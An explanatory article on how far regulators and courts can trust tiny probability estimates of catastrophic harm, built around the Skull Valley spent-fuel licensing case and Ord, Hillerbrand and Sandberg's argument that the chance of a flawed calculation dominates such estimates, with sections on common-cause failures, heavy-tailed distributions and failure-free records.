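# Reliability of very small probability estimates of catastrophic harm in regulatory and legal decisions

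## Very small probabilities and how the law uses them

*In the Matter of Private Fuel Storage, LLC* (2005) concerned whether spent reactor fuel could be stored in Skull Valley, Utah, beneath a route that F-16 fighter jets fly some 7,000 times a year. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a tribunal within the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), put the chance of a crash breaking open a fuel canister at no more than 0.86 in a million per year. This was below the limit of one in a million, and the Board ruled for the applicant by two votes to one.

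A very small probability estimate is a stated chance of harm, usually under one in ten thousand per year or per use, that is too low to check by counting how often the harm occurs. Engineers produce such estimates for reactors, aircraft, rockets and chemical plants, and agencies and courts must decide how far to rely on them. The Skull Valley case illustrates the basic ideas well because the judges set out their arithmetic and one of them disputed it.

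### What the number means

Probability has two common meanings. It can be a long-run frequency, the share of similar cases in which an event happens. For example, anyone with the accident records and the mileage can calculate the F-16's crash rate per mile flown. Probability can also be a degree of belief, which is how strongly a person expects something given what they know.

The Board considered both kinds of number at its first hearing, in 2002. The applicant argued that a pilot about to eject would steer the failing jet away from the site. Accident reports supported the claim that pilots still had control of the aircraft in 90 percent of the relevant crashes, and the Board accepted it. The claim that a pilot in control would steer away 95 percent of the time came from expert opinion, and the Board found it too uncertain for a safety decision. Together, the two figures would have cut the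 crash probability by about 85 percent and brought it under the limit. Without that reduction, the Board blocked the licence, as the NRC (2003) announced in March 2003.

A related distinction is between chance and ignorance. A fair die has a one in six chance of landing on a six, and further study of the die will not change that. A bent coin has a bias that a gambler does not know but could learn from more tosses. An accident estimate usually involves both kinds of uncertainty. Judge Peter Lam, who dissented in 2005, thought that most of the uncertainty in the Skull Valley estimate came from ignorance. The applicant had only 57 usable accident reports, and only 15 of them recorded the speed at impact, so its experts estimated the missing speeds statistically. When they repeated the calculation with only the 15 recorded speeds, the result rose above one in a million, but its margin of error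 was too wide for it to be useful. Utah's expert also showed that a different way of fitting a curve to the crash speeds raised one calculated value by about a third, from 0.375 to 0.506 in a million. This last problem is an example of model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the structure of a model fits the world.

An estimate also differs from an upper bound, a value that the probability is argued not to exceed. The Board's majority treated its figure of 0.86 in a million as closer to an upper bound. The calculation assumed, for example, that every crash was a direct hit and that a jet skidding into the casks lost no force on the way. The majority believed that such cautious assumptions made the result at least five times too high, which would put a best estimate below 0.2 in a million. But the Board had multiplied an upper bound on the chance of a breach by a crash rate that was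 itself an estimate, and it conceded that the crash rate looked more precise than it was. If the crash rate was too low, the true probability could exceed 0.86 in a million.

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. A one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills 10,000 people gives an expected harm of 0.01 deaths per year, as does a one-in-a-hundred chance per year of a single death. *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions*, a textbook chapter, explains an expected value as the average consequence if the event were repeated many times. This average can be observed in yearly statistics for car accidents, but it can only be calculated for a catastrophe that may happen once or never.

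### How analysts build the number

There is no record of F-16s crashing into fuel stores, so analysts use probabilistic risk assessment, which splits an accident into component failures, assigns each a probability and combines them. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC reserves the term for methods that describe risk as a set of accident scenarios with a frequency for each.

The usual diagram is an event tree. It starts from an initiating event and branches at each point where things can go better or worse. In Skull Valley the initiating event was a crash into the site, and the parties agreed on a standard formula for its yearly probability:

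P = C × N × A / w

C is the number of crashes per mile flown, N the number of flights per year, A the area of the site in square miles and w the width of the airway in miles. If flights spread evenly across the airway, each one covers an average of A / w miles above the site. The formula therefore multiplies the miles flown over the site each year by the crash rate per mile. The result was 4.29 in a million per year.

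Engineers next calculated how fast and how steep an impact the canister would survive, and compared this with past F-16 crashes around the world. At most 20 percent of crashes might breach the canister. The applicant brought no evidence on the last step, the chance that a breach would expose the public to more radiation than the rules allow, so the Board in effect treated such exposure as certain.

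| Step | Probability of this step | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| An F-16 crashes into the site | 4.29 in a million per year | 4.29 in a million per year |
| The crash breaches a canister | at most 0.20, given a crash | at most 0.86 in a million per year |
| The release exceeds the dose limit | taken as 1, given a breach | at most 0.86 in a million per year |

If the applicant had shown that half of all breaches would stay within the dose limit, the final figure would have dropped to 0.43 in a million. A reactor assessment works the same way but has far more branches. Analysts treat internal faults, fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds as separate hazard groups, and add up the frequencies of all the paths that end in damage.

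Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is valid only if each probability takes account of the steps before it. Two pumps that each fail once in a thousand demands will both fail once in a million if their failures are independent. If a single flood can stop both, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the true figure may be close to the frequency of the flood. The stated number may also be unusable because of a flaw in the theory, model or calculation, known as an argument failure.

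### Four uses in law

Some rules set a limit on estimated risk that an operator must meet. Under the eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the US regulations for commercial spaceflight, a company may launch a rocket only if the calculated risk to the public satisfies fixed criteria, however useful the launch may be.

In Skull Valley, by contrast, the NRC used the number as a reason to ignore a risk. It requires a nuclear facility to withstand every "credible" accident, and an accident below the threshold does not count as credible. Utah wanted to show how a breached canister would affect the public, but the Board rejected that evidence as immaterial because a breach was too improbable. Once a risk falls below such a threshold, the size of the possible harm is legally irrelevant. The choice of threshold therefore matters as much as the estimate. For reactors the NRC uses about one in ten million per year,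 and the Skull Valley estimate of 0.86 in a million is far above that limit. The NRC's Commissioners rejected Utah's appeals in September 2005 and cleared the way for a licence by three votes to one (NRC, 2005). United States courts similarly let agencies leave "remote and speculative" risks out of environmental reviews.

An agency can also use the probability in a cost-benefit comparison. The Board suggested that the parties might settle if the applicant built an earth bank to shield the casks. As an invented example, suppose the bank costs $5 million and removes the whole risk, and a breach would do $10 billion of damage. At 0.86 in a million per year, over forty years, the bank prevents an expected loss of $344,000, so it is not worth building on those terms. If the true probability is a hundred times higher, the bank prevents an expected loss of $34.4 million and pays for itself almost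 seven times over. Any error in the probability changes the expected benefit proportionally, whereas under a fixed threshold an error affects the decision only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold.

Finally, a probability estimate can be evidence for or against an injunction or liability. A court asked to stop an activity will want to know how likely and how severe the harm would be. After an accident, a court may ask whether the defendant failed to take a precaution that cost less than the expected harm, a test that Judge Learned Hand expressed as a formula in 1947. In such cases the estimate is one piece of evidence among others, and the other side can challenge it.

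The standard of proof complicates findings about very small risks. The Board decided the case on a preponderance of the evidence, which ordinarily means that a claim is more likely true than not. Its finding that the risk was below one in a million was itself a claim about probability. Suppose a judge is 60 percent sure that the risk is 0.86 in a million and otherwise thinks it is ten in a million. Under that standard, the judge would find that the risk is below the limit. Yet the judge's overall probability of the accident, averaged over the two possibilities, is about 4.5 in a million, well above the limit.

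### Numerical limits in force

The figures below differ in size and legal force. The launch criteria bind operators. The aircraft figure is a guideline for interpreting the words "extremely improbable" in the binding rule on catastrophic failures. It comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offers manufacturers one acceptable way to comply. Core damage frequency, the yearly rate at which a reactor's fuel would suffer severe damage, is also a guideline. The NRC (1998) described it as an objective subsidiary to the agency's health goals, and Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* explains that applicants under the newer Part 53 rules propose their own risk measures and targets. A Dutch decree on environmental quality, the Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving, sets a binding limit for most homes, schools and hospitals near hazardous plants.

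| Risk | Figure | Unit | Official source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor core damage, United States | 1 in 10,000 | per reactor per year | NRC, Regulatory Guide 1.174 (guideline) |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure, United States | on the order of 1 in a billion | per flight hour, for each failure condition | FAA, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B (guideline) |
| Rocket launch, public as a whole, United States | 1 in 10,000 | expected casualties per launch | eCFR, 14 CFR 450.101(a) (binding) |
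| Rocket launch, any one member of the public, United States | 1 in a million | probability of casualty per launch | eCFR, 14 CFR 450.101(a) (binding) |
| Hazardous plants, the Netherlands | 1 in a million | probability of death per year for a person who stays unprotected at one spot | Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving (binding) |

The aircraft figure covers only one flight hour and one type of failure, which makes it look far stricter than the others. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators aimed for less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million flight hours. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill, and divided the target rate by 100 to set the limit for each. If all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would have a three in ten thousand chance per year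 of a catastrophic failure, which is three times the guideline for core damage in a reactor.

A rule can also change while its numerical limit stays the same, if the limit applies to a different unit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) applied the one-in-a-million limit for individuals near a launch to each hazard separately. The present rule is stricter because it applies the same limit to the combined risk from debris, toxic release and blast.

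### Why one in a hundred can be checked and one in a billion cannot

If a manufacturer claims that a valve fails once in a hundred uses, a thousand trials should produce about ten failures. A hundred failures would refute the claim, and the test might take a week.

For rarer events, testing can usually provide at best a long run without failure. If the probability of failure is p per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in n hours is about e^(−np), which falls to 5 percent when np reaches 3. A run of n hours without failure therefore supports, with 95 percent confidence, only the claim that p is below 3/n. Supporting a claim that p is below one in a billion per hour would take three billion hours without that failure. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to fly that many hours, and the design would be obsolete long before then.

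A single facility's record provides less evidence. Over forty years of operation, the Skull Valley store would have had a 99.997 percent chance of no breach if the Board's figure was right, and a 99.66 percent chance if the true risk was a hundred times higher. Forty years without a breach would therefore have barely helped to distinguish between the two levels of risk.

Splitting an accident into steps is appealing mainly because analysts can check each step. If three safeguards each fail one time in a thousand when needed, multiplying those rates gives a one-in-a-billion chance that all three fail, and a few thousand trials of each safeguard can test its individual rate. But separate trials cannot show that the safeguards would fail independently in a real emergency, or that analysts have listed every way the system could fail. The FAA therefore generally considers a calculation alone insufficient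 to show that a failure is extremely improbable. It also tells designers to assume that any single component will fail, whatever its calculated probability of failure, and to ensure that the aircraft survives.

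## Theory: the chance that the calculation itself is wrong

Probability theory offers a general justification for the FAA's reluctance to rely on calculation alone. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set it out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which the *Journal of Risk Research* published in 2010. They ask what a reader should conclude from a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Because the report's argument may contain an unnoticed mistake, its figure is the probability of catastrophe given that the argument is sound.

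### The formula

Let X stand for the catastrophe occurring and A for the argument being sound, meaning that it has no flaw that makes its result unusable. The symbol ¬A means that the argument is unsound. The rules of probability then give:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

P(X) is the overall probability of the catastrophe, which is what a regulator wants to know. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and it is the only figure in the report. P(A) and P(¬A) are the probabilities that the argument is sound or unsound, and they add up to one. P(X|¬A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

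In the paper's example, P(X|A) is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader thinks the catastrophe would be unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and sets P(X|¬A) at one in a thousand as well. The first term of the formula comes to just under one in a billion and the second to one in a million, so P(X) is just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would be about a thousand times more likely to have been flawed than sound.

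The same holds for a report that calls a catastrophe impossible. P(X|A) is then zero, but P(X) is still one in a million.

The correction matters only when the report's estimate is very small. In the table, both of the reader's one-in-a-thousand judgements stay the same and only that estimate changes.

| Estimate in the report | Estimate after correction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | just under 1 in 10 | falls by 0.1 percent |
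| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | none |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | doubles |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | rises about a thousandfold |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | rises about a millionfold |

When the report's figure is below one in a million, its exact size hardly affects the corrected estimate. Refining the calculation until it yields one in a trillion instead of one in a billion lowers the corrected estimate by about 0.1 percent. An analyst can lower it much further only by making a better case that the argument is sound or that a flaw in it would be harmless.

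Ord and colleagues add that the correction is worth making only when the stakes are also high. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of 1,000 lives, but the same extra chance of a house fire is negligible.

### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually distinguish model uncertainty from uncertainty about the values they put into the model. Ord and colleagues find this too crude because it leaves out calculation errors and failures of the background theory. They divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for instance, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model of the asteroid's path from observations, and computes the result. The theory need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many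 problems although it is not exactly true.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is an example of a failed theory. He used the planet's temperature and its conduction of heat to calculate an age of 20 to 40 million years. The modern figure is about 4.5 billion. Physicists did not yet know of radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from within, so the estimate would have been wrong however carefully he had built the model.

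The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 went wrong because of a modelling error. Its designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the relevant theory but left out of their model the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The scientists made this error even though they knew the stakes were high and worked in one of the most exact sciences.

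Ord and colleagues cite the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999, as an example of a calculation error. A piece of Lockheed Martin's control software used Imperial units, but the NASA software it worked with was written for metric ones.

If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct, the chance that the whole argument is sound is:

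P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Here P(M|T) is the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is. In an invented example, the theory has a 99.9 percent chance of being adequate, and the model and the calculations have 99 percent each. The argument then has a 97.9 percent chance of being sound, which leaves about one chance in fifty of a flaw.

P(C) is unconditional in the formula because Ord and colleagues assume that calculations go wrong equally often whether or not the model fits. This is debatable, since a more detailed model may fit the world better but also give its users more chances to make mistakes. The chance of error also grows with the length of the argument. One collider safety analysis needed about 30 steps, and even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to about 0.3 percent.

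### Borrowed error rates

Ideally, one would estimate P(¬A) by taking a large sample of risk assessments and counting those with a fatal flaw. Ord and colleagues know of no reliable statistics even on calculation errors in risk assessments, so they use error rates from scientific publishing and medicine instead.

Ord and colleagues' first source is the rate at which journals retract papers. They report that Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues (2007), in *How many scientific papers should be retracted?*, found a raw rate of 6.3 in 100,000 in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. Cokol and colleagues estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues regard the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious error, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

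But journals also retract papers for fraud, which is a different problem from an honest mistake in a risk assessment. On this point, Ord and colleagues rely on Nath and colleagues. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* reports their finding that, of 395 articles retracted between 1982 and 2002, 61.8 percent contained unintentional errors and 27.1 percent involved misconduct. *Misconduct Policies in High-Impact Biomedical Journals* describes a later study by Fang and colleagues of 2,047 retracted articles, which attributed 21.3 percent to error and 67.4 percent to misconduct. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* gives an overall retraction rate of 6.0 in 10,000 for papers from 1999 to 2022, almost ten times the older figure. If Fang's share for error applied to those papers, about 1.3 in 10,000 would have been retracted for honest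 mistakes.

The second rate comes from hospitals. Across several studies, staff made errors in a median of about 5 percent of drug administrations. Between 15 and 40 percent of these errors concerned the dose, so staff got the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 percent of administrations. Ord and colleagues suppose that risk analysts are more reliable than this, though probably not by many orders of magnitude, and they consider one mistake in a thousand simple calculations a reasonable figure. Their step from hospital staff to risk analysts is a guess, because a nurse on a busy ward and an engineer with months to check a report work under very different conditions.

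García-Berthou and Alcaraz (2004) found flaws in about 11 percent of a sample of statistical results published in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Jeng (2006), in *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests*, accepted this finding but thought many of the flaws minor. Three of the 21 faulty results in *Nature* came from one column of one table, which gave 0.001 where it presumably should have given "less than 0.001". Jeng also showed that García-Berthou and Alcaraz had misused a statistical test in a separate analysis of the last digits of published values. Jeng was apparently the first to report this mistake, although readers had opened the article more than 25,000 times. Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman (2008), in *(Errors in statistical tests)^3*, then collected 190 more values and concluded that the digits were uneven after all, though they suspected selective publication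 more than miscalculation.

The error rate among results can differ widely from the share of papers that contain an error. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies Ord and colleagues' argument to courts, restates the 11 percent of results as one in ten articles. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* found that 9.7 percent of p-values (a standard measure of statistical significance) did not match the figures beside them, but 49.6 percent of articles contained at least one such mismatch. Only 12.9 percent had one large enough to change whether a result counted as significant.

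*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent rate for technical papers. The researchers ran 2,500 published AI papers through a checker built on the language model GPT-5, which flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Depending on the journal or conference, 24 to 36 percent of papers had at least one mistake that might affect the results or mislead a reader. The researchers examined 316 flagged mistakes themselves and confirmed 83 percent. The checker found only 60 percent of the errors they planted in other papers, so the true number could be higher. However, a mistake that might mislead a reader is much less serious than one that invalidates a paper's conclusion.

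The next table uses each rate in turn as P(¬A) and leaves the rest of the worked example unchanged.

| Stand-in for P(¬A) | Rate | Corrected estimate, per million |
|---|---|---|
| MEDLINE papers that journals retracted | 0.0063% | 0.064 |
| The same, adjusted for equal scrutiny | 0.1 to 1% | 1 to 10 |
| Hospital drug administrations with a dose error | 1 to 2% | 10 to 20 |
| Flawed results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | 11% | 110 |
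| AI papers with a potentially serious mistake | 24 to 36% | 240 to 360 |

The corrected estimates differ by a factor of more than 5,000, and the data give no particular reason to choose the rate of one in a thousand that Ord and colleagues used. The true rate for risk assessments could be higher or lower. Schneier (2009) posted the paper's abstract on his security blog, in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*. One reader objected that physicists had examined the collider safety reports far more closely than an ordinary paper. Another thought that arguments from old, simple principles fail less often than intricate calculations. Both points are fair, but they would have to lower the error rate enormously to justify the original figure, since even the lowest rate in the table is 63,000 times larger than one in a billion.

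### Adding a second argument

Ord and colleagues recommend several ways to make P(¬A) smaller. Other researchers can repeat the calculations, one team can attempt an objective assessment while a second tries to demonstrate a risk, and analysts can test a model's predictions against smaller, more common accidents. Ord and colleagues believe these methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, but they give no data. Each check also has limits. For example, repeating the arithmetic would expose a mix-up of units, but not an error like Kelvin's, which came from not knowing about radioactivity.

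A separate argument for the same conclusion can protect against all three kinds of error. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, call the combination a "two-legged" argument and compare it to a system with two different versions of a program, which works as long as either version does. The second argument must be able to support the conclusion alone. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) calls such arguments "alternative" and those that each cover only part of the claim "complementary". Adding a complementary argument introduces another possible source of error.

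Suppose that two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that either one, if sound, puts the risk at one in a billion. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With P(X|¬A) still at one in a thousand, the risk from both being flawed is one in a billion, and the total risk is about two in a billion. Adding the second argument cuts the corrected estimate by a factor of about 500.

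Now suppose that both arguments depend on one shared assumption, which has a one in 10,000 chance of being false. Each also has a nine in 10,000 chance of a flaw of its own, so each is still about as reliable as before. The chance that both fail is now:

0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.000101

This is about a hundred times higher than for independent arguments, and almost all of it comes from the shared assumption. The corrected estimate is about one in ten million. A third or fourth argument with the same assumption would make almost no difference. If nobody knows how far two arguments overlap, the chance that both fail could be as high as the failure rate of the more reliable one. At Skull Valley, two teams working separately from the same 57 accident reports would have shared any fault in those reports.

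People who check an argument can also share blind spots. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and listed results for eleven AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all eleven together caught 93. If the systems had missed errors independently at the rates Litvak measured, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would probably have caught every one. Several of the systems were versions of the same model, which may explain part of the overlap. But all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The missing lithium-7 in the Castle Bravo model was also an omission. Litvak used an AI model for the scoring and only spot-checked it, so the exact counts are less certain than the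 overall pattern.

The same difficulty arises in safety cases, structured arguments developers use to show that a system is safe enough. In an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), one claim is that monitoring will detect new cyberattacks within a day, and another is that staff will take the AI system offline within a day if it is no longer safe. The calculation treats the claims as independent, although the same team and budget may support both.

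### Objections

Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can, in general, lower an estimate as easily as raise it, but they point out that when the report's figure is extremely low, practically any value of P(X|¬A) will be higher, so the average must rise. This assumes that the report's figure is a best estimate. If the best estimate at Skull Valley was 0.2 in a million, as the majority's reasoning implied, adding a correction of up to 0.66 in a million would still leave the total at or below the published 0.86 in a million.

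Another worry is that the argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. One of Schneier's readers invented the "pencilet", a process that turns all matter into pencil when someone drops a pencil fast enough. He assumed a one in 10,000 chance that physicists are wrong to dismiss the idea and, if they are, a one in ten chance that pencilets are real. With six billion people alive, that makes 60,000 expected deaths per pencil dropped, though the reader miscalculated the figure as millions. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so and the two risks cancel out.

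That works for pencils, but it works less well once someone has proposed a mechanism, however speculative, because the two sides no longer balance exactly. A regulator must then judge how plausible the mechanism is, and the formula does not help with that judgment. Another reader noted that leaving the collider off could also be fatal, if humanity someday needed the physics it would have revealed. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues for taking unlikely disasters seriously and still finds the objection reasonable. He thinks any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. He considers the objection irrelevant to AI, because some experts give probabilities of disaster that are far from tiny, but it still applies to risks of one in a billion.

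The argument also applies to itself, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. Their preprint has P(X|A) in one place where the reasoning requires P(X|¬A), though this error does not affect the argument. They imagine a reader who is 90 percent sure that their method is wrong and that reports should be taken at face value. The reader's estimate would be 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure. However, the highest figure dominates any average of this kind. A campaigner who persuades a regulator to give 10 percent weight to a claim of one in a thousand will push the estimate to at least one in 10,000, however low the other estimates are.

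The most damaging objection is that nobody knows P(X|¬A). A flawed proof of safety does not make an activity dangerous. One of Schneier's readers observed that if he published a paper arguing that a pink unicorn would not impale him, an error in it would not put him in more danger. In the worked example, the correction changes nothing if P(X|¬A) is also one in a billion, but it raises the estimate to about one in 2,000 if P(X|¬A) is one half. The corrected number can therefore be as arbitrary as the one it replaces, and Ord and colleagues concede that P(X|¬A) is the hardest term to estimate.

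Assigning equal probabilities out of ignorance does not solve the problem, because the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *What are the odds?* (2025) gives an example from AI risk. An analyst who knows nothing about a safeguard might give it a 50 percent chance of working after an earlier one has failed. If the safeguard can work in two equally likely ways, and the earlier failure rules one of them out, an equally uninformed analyst would give it 25 percent.

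Setting P(X|¬A) to one, the worst case, gives a valid upper bound, but that bound can never be lower than P(¬A). Under this assumption, if the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, no activity could meet a limit of one in a million. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* for a formal treatment of confidence in safety claims, but still expect expert judgement to play an important part.

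Ord and colleagues calculate how low P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, must be for the risk to be acceptable, so they don't have to estimate it. Suppose an accident would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, and society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths. The probability of the accident must then be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|¬A) must be below 0.15 percent, and anyone who wants to proceed has to explain why it is.

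Sometimes other evidence limits P(X|¬A). One of Schneier's readers distinguished hazards with at least some data, such as earthquakes, from those that exist only in speculative theory, and the correction is much less arbitrary for the first kind. At Skull Valley, a jet could breach a canister only by crashing into the site, and the Board put the chance of a crash at 4.29 in a million per year. If this crash rate is right, the worst that a flaw in the engineers' breach analysis could mean is that every crash causes a breach. If the estimated risk is 0.86 in a million when the analysis is sound, a 5 percent chance of such a flaw would raise the overall risk above the limit of one in a million. If the sound estimate is 0.2 in a million, the chance of a flaw would have to be about 20 percent.

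## Theory: how assumptions about independence, extremes and missing failures change the estimate

Changing one reasonable assumption can greatly change a risk estimate, even when the calculation contains no mistakes. The smaller the estimate, the more it can change.

### Shared failures

Suppose a plant has two safeguards, each of which fails once in 10,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 100 million demands. Now suppose that 5 percent of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a faulty maintenance procedure. The chance that both fail is then:

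0.05 × 0.0001 + (0.95 × 0.0001)² ≈ 0.000005

If 5 percent of failures are shared, the combined failure probability is one in 200,000, about 500 times the figure under independence, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Even a shared fraction of 0.1 percent would make the result eleven times the independent figure. Making each safeguard ten times more reliable improves the combined figure a hundredfold under independence, but only tenfold if 5 percent of failures are still shared.

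Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. Rowlands and El-Shanawany report in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* that British analysts normally use it for the country's advanced gas-cooled reactors and set its value with the Unified Partial Method. American analysts mostly use alpha factors, which they estimate from operating records. For a pair of components, the alpha factor is the fraction of all failure events in which one cause disabled both.

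*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a factor of 1.07 percent for one category of motor-driven pump failures and 3.47 percent for failures with environmental causes, such as debris or abnormal temperatures. Because a joint event disables two pumps, each pump shares about 2.1 percent of its failures with the other in the first case and 6.7 percent in the second. In the example above, the combined risk would be about 210 or 670 times the independent figure.

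Such factors are based on little data, and they become harder to estimate as common-cause events become rarer. US plants recorded 32.8 of these events a year in 1997–2001 but only 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Analysts therefore combine the counts for one type of component with a prior distribution, a starting estimate drawn from a wider set of equipment. Ma and colleagues found that replacing a general starting estimate with one specific to valves had effects ranging from lowering the final factors by 20 percent to doubling them.

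The estimate also depends on which years of data are included. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes how successive updates moved the start of the data from 1985 to 1991 and then to 1997, to leave out earlier periods with many more events. This is sensible if plants have really improved, but that is a judgement. Analysts also need engineering judgement to decide which events count as common-cause failures, although several people check each decision.

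### Thin and heavy tails

Many estimates depend on the chance that a quantity such as wind speed will exceed what a structure can survive. Analysts often fit a curve to past measurements and estimate the chance from its tail. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thin tail, so probability falls very fast as values get more extreme. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a similar shape in the middle but a heavy tail.

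The table compares the two distributions after scaling the t distribution to the same variance. Its variance is 3 before scaling, so the scaling divides every value by the square root of 3.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Chance of a higher value, normal | Chance of a higher value, scaled t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 in 100 | 2.0 in 100 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.3 in 1,000 | 6.9 in 1,000 | 5 |
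| 4 | 3.2 in 100,000 | 3.1 in 1,000 | about 100 |
| 5 | 2.9 in 10 million | 1.6 in 1,000 | about 5,600 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | about a million |

The heavy-tailed curve gives a lower risk than the thin-tailed curve at two standard deviations, but a risk thousands of times higher at five. Even if the heavy-tailed curve is right, a sample of 100 measurements has an 85 percent chance of containing none above five standard deviations, so the absence of such readings is weak evidence for the thin tail.

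### Extrapolating beyond the record

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate a tail without choosing one curve for all the data. It uses only the largest observations. For a wide class of distributions, the amount y by which an observation exceeds a high threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, and a negative ξ implies a maximum possible value. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

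Suppose that a river has risen above a certain mark in 50 floods, about one a year, and that σ is half a metre. An engineer wants to know the chance of a flood four metres above the mark.

| Shape ξ | Expected floods more than 1 metre above the mark, out of 50 | Chance that a flood exceeds the mark by 4 metres |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 5 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0 | 7 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 1 in 120 |

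The three shapes fit the record almost equally well. With 50 floods, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, so a best estimate of zero would not rule out either of the other two shapes. But the chance of the four-metre flood differs across the three by a factor of more than 80,000.

The method also assumes that the threshold is high enough for the approximation to hold, that floods are independent and that the river's behaviour does not change over time. Above all, it assumes that the largest floods have the same kinds of cause as the recorded ones. If a dam upstream could burst, fifty years of data on rain floods would provide no information about the resulting wave.

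### Probability and the size of the loss

*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) distinguishes the probability of crossing a threshold from the expected loss beyond it. Suppose an accident that kills at least 1,000 people has a one-in-a-million chance per year. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.001 expected deaths a year, but that is correct only if every such accident kills exactly 1,000 people.

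If deaths follow a power law, the chance of more than x deaths is proportional to x^(−α), and the average loss beyond a threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold. At α = 1.16, which corresponds to the rule of thumb that 20 percent of people own 80 percent of the land, the expected loss from events beyond the threshold is more than seven times the simple product of the threshold and the probability of exceeding it. At α = 1.05, it is 21 times the product. For a normal distribution, it is only 6 percent more than the product when the threshold has a one in 10,000 chance of being exceeded. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite unless losses have a ceiling. Real losses do have one, such as the world's population, and for these values of α the assumed ceiling largely determines the average.

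The chance of a loss above a threshold and the expected loss from such losses can move in opposite directions. Taleb shows this by increasing the spread of a lognormal distribution, which is skewed, while holding its mean constant. If the spread parameter rises from 0.5 to 2, the chance of a loss above the mean falls from 40 to 16 percent, but the share of the expected loss that comes from such losses rises from 60 to 84 percent. A rule based only on the chance of crossing that threshold would count this as an improvement. However, Taleb also finds that expected losses are more prone to model error than threshold probabilities, so a regulator who switches to expected loss is using a more relevant number that is harder to estimate.

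### Records without failures

The earlier figure of three billion failure-free hours comes from what statisticians call the rule of three, under which n hours without a failure can show only that the failure rate is below 3/n per hour. A single failure raises that bound to about 4.7/n, so a claim of one in a billion per hour would then need about 4.7 billion hours.

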